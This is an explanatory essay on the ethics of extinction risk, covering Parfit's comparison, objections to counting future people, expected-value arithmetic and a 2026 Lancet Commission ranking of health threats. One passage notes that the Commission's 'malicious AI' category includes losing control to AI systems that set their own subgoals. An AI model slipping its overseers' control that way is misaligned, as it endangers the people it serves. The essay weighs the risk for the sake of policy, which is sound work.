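In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put Parfit's comparison to members of the public in Britain and the United States. As he had predicted, most did not see extinction as uniquely bad. More people agreed with him when asked to consider the long-term consequences, and still more when told that the survivors would go on to build an extremely good world. Part of the disagreement therefore seems to come from what people picture when they answer, rather than from a settled belief that the distant future doesn't matter.

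### Objections to counting the future

Many philosophers doubt that a person who never exists can lose anything. In the 1970s Jan Narveson argued that it is good to make people happy but morally neutral to create more happy people. On this view, the only losses in the last step of Parfit's comparison are the lives of 82 million people and whatever they had hoped for, so Parfit's ranking is wrong.

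Parfit replied in the same book that large policies change who meets whom and when they have children. If governments let people burn all the fossil fuels, the people alive in 200 years will be different from those who would otherwise have been born. As long as their lives are worth living, none of them can say that the policy made them worse off, because without it they would not exist. Someone who cares only about harm to particular people therefore has trouble explaining why it is wrong to leave future generations a ruined climate.

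Parfit also described a serious problem with counting possible people. If more happy lives always make the world better, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. He called this the repugnant conclusion. Philosophers have not agreed on a theory that avoids both problems.

Extinction might still be especially bad for people alive today. Samuel Scheffler argues in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that much of what people value depends on others living after them. Someone who knew humanity would soon end might see little point in a long search for a cancer cure. This supports giving extinction some extra weight, but far less than the weight of 10¹⁶ lives.

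A different objection concerns the multiplication. If extinction costs 10¹⁶ lives, a minute change in its probability outweighs almost anything else. Bostrom calculates the value of lowering the risk by one millionth of a percentage point:

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives

The same method makes particle colliders look alarming. The upper limit on the danger from accelerators was 1 in 10 billion per century, which comes to a million expected deaths if future people count. Kent would see this as a reason for a stricter safety standard. Others see it as a sign that multiplying by the number of deaths is the wrong way to handle such small probabilities.

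One proposed remedy is to ignore any risk below a cutoff, such as one in a million. But a government facing 1,000 independent risks of one in two million would then ignore them all, even though the chance of at least one happening is about 1 in 2,000. Another remedy is to put a ceiling on how bad any outcome can be. With a low enough ceiling, extinction would no longer dominate, but the choice of ceiling would largely decide the ranking.

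This objection is much stronger against strangelets than against AI or nuclear war. The superforecasters' figure of 0.38% for AI is about 1 in 260, which is not tiny by any ordinary standard. The objection becomes relevant to AI when someone is deciding whether to fund one small project, because the chance that a single project prevents extinction may be minute.

Critics also worry about people alive now. Peter Singer warned in a 2021 essay, *The Hinge of History*, that viewing present problems in terms of extinction can make them seem almost insignificant and can seem to justify almost anything that helps humanity survive. Poverty and disease already kill millions of people every year, and an argument based on 10¹⁶ future lives could make those deaths look unimportant.

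However, people alive now would also die in an extinction. With today's population, the superforecasters' figure for AI gives:

0.38% × 8.2 billion ≈ 31 million expected deaths

This is a good reason to take the hazard seriously even if only people alive today count. Future people matter to the decision when the same money would save more lives today if spent on something else. A government that gave future people no weight should then spend the money there instead.

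### The Lancet Commission's ranking

In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* published a ranking that includes both extinction threats and ordinary causes of ill health. The Commission examined hundreds of possible threats and chose 17 that governments, funders and industry could realistically act on, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

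The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* describes a pyramid. Threats that could cause human extinction by 2100 are at the top, major catastrophic threats are below them, and the wider range of causes that shape health is at the bottom.

Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the Commission judged two of 17 threats to have "extinction potential", despite their low probability: nuclear conflict followed by famine, and malicious AI, including its use to make new biological weapons. The other 15 include smoking, air pollution, conventional war, natural pandemics and climate change.

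The Commission compared the threats in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. For each of the 15 threats, the Commission modelled a plausible best and a plausible worst future from 2025 to 2100 and took the difference as the loss that policy could avoid. That loss exceeded a billion DALYs for every threat, and a billion DALYs is about twice the toll of Covid-19.

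| Threat | Avoidable DALYs, 2025 to 2100 |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 billion |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 billion |
| Income inequality | 13.8 billion |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 billion |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 billion |
| Climate change | 1.89 billion |

The two threats at the top of the pyramid therefore rank below obesity, education and inequality in DALYs. The table combines how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how much of it better policy could prevent, so it does not show that obesity is more dangerous than nuclear war in the ordinary sense. Obesity is already widespread, whereas nuclear war may never happen. The rows also overlap, so adding them together would count some harms twice.

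DALYs also leave out most of what concerned Parfit, because people who are never born add nothing to the count. Dockrill reports that better education lowers the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth. By the same logic, a world without people would have no burden. The Commission avoids this absurd result by giving extinction threats their own place in the pyramid, outside the DALY ranking.

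Counting later generations could reverse the order. Malicious AI is 12.7 billion DALYs behind obesity. If the chance of extinction is 0.4%, roughly the superforecasters' figure, the lost future would have to contain:

12.7 billion ÷ 0.4% ≈ 3.2 trillion healthy years

A population of 9 billion would live that many healthy years in about 350 years. At the AI experts' estimate of a 3% risk, 47 years would be enough. Both results assume that policy could remove the whole risk and that obesity would do no avoidable harm after 2100. If obesity instead kept causing its average of about 308 million avoidable DALYs a year, the expected loss from AI would never match it, because a 3% chance of losing 9 billion healthy years annually is an expected loss of 270 million a year. Extinction outweighs ordinary harms in the long run only if people eventually solve most of them.

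The climate figure is hard to compare with the figures for AI and nuclear war. Europa Press reports that the Commission adjusted those two figures for the probability of each disaster. For climate change, it compared warming of about 1.8°C with 4.4°C, although RAND puts the chance of more than 4°C below 1%. Weighting the 4.4°C case by its probability would lower the climate figure, but including omitted harms such as drought and displacement would raise it. *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) reports that the Commission does not expect climate change to threaten extinction before 2100.

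*Is The World Ending?* (Anderson, 2026) traces the extinction odds to the 2022 tournament, so the Commission's work is not independent support for the tournament's figures. The odds may also be out of date. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, though one researcher's opinion is weak evidence too.

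"Malicious AI" is also a misleading name for what the Commission assessed. A passage that Cribb quotes includes the loss of control to AI systems that set their own subgoals, so the category covers rogue AI as well as malicious use. The tournament's question was about extinction by AI in general, so its odds fit this category better than the name suggests, but it has no separate odds for rogue AI or malicious use.

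Most of the expected deaths from nuclear war probably come from wars with survivors. The Commission estimates that preventing nuclear conflict could avoid about 133 million deaths. With a future population of about 9 billion, the tournament's odds of nuclear extinction would account for only part of that:

- superforecasters: 0.074% × 9 billion ≈ 7 million deaths
- nuclear experts: 0.55% × 9 billion ≈ 50 million deaths

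The Commission accepted that asteroids and supervolcanoes could in theory cause extinction, but left them out because they are so unlikely to do so this century. The tournament supports that choice. Superforecasters gave natural hazards other than disease a 0.05% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100. Even if every such catastrophe killed all 9 billion people, and each person lost 70 healthy years, the expected loss would be:

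0.05% × 9 billion × 70 ≈ 315 million DALYs

This is less than a third of the Commission's one-billion mark.

The Commission left out mirror life because it did not think anyone could yet quantify the danger. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with the Commission's co-chair, describes mirror life as too early to include. The Commission left out asteroids because it considers their risk small, but the absence of mirror life does not mean it considers that risk small too.
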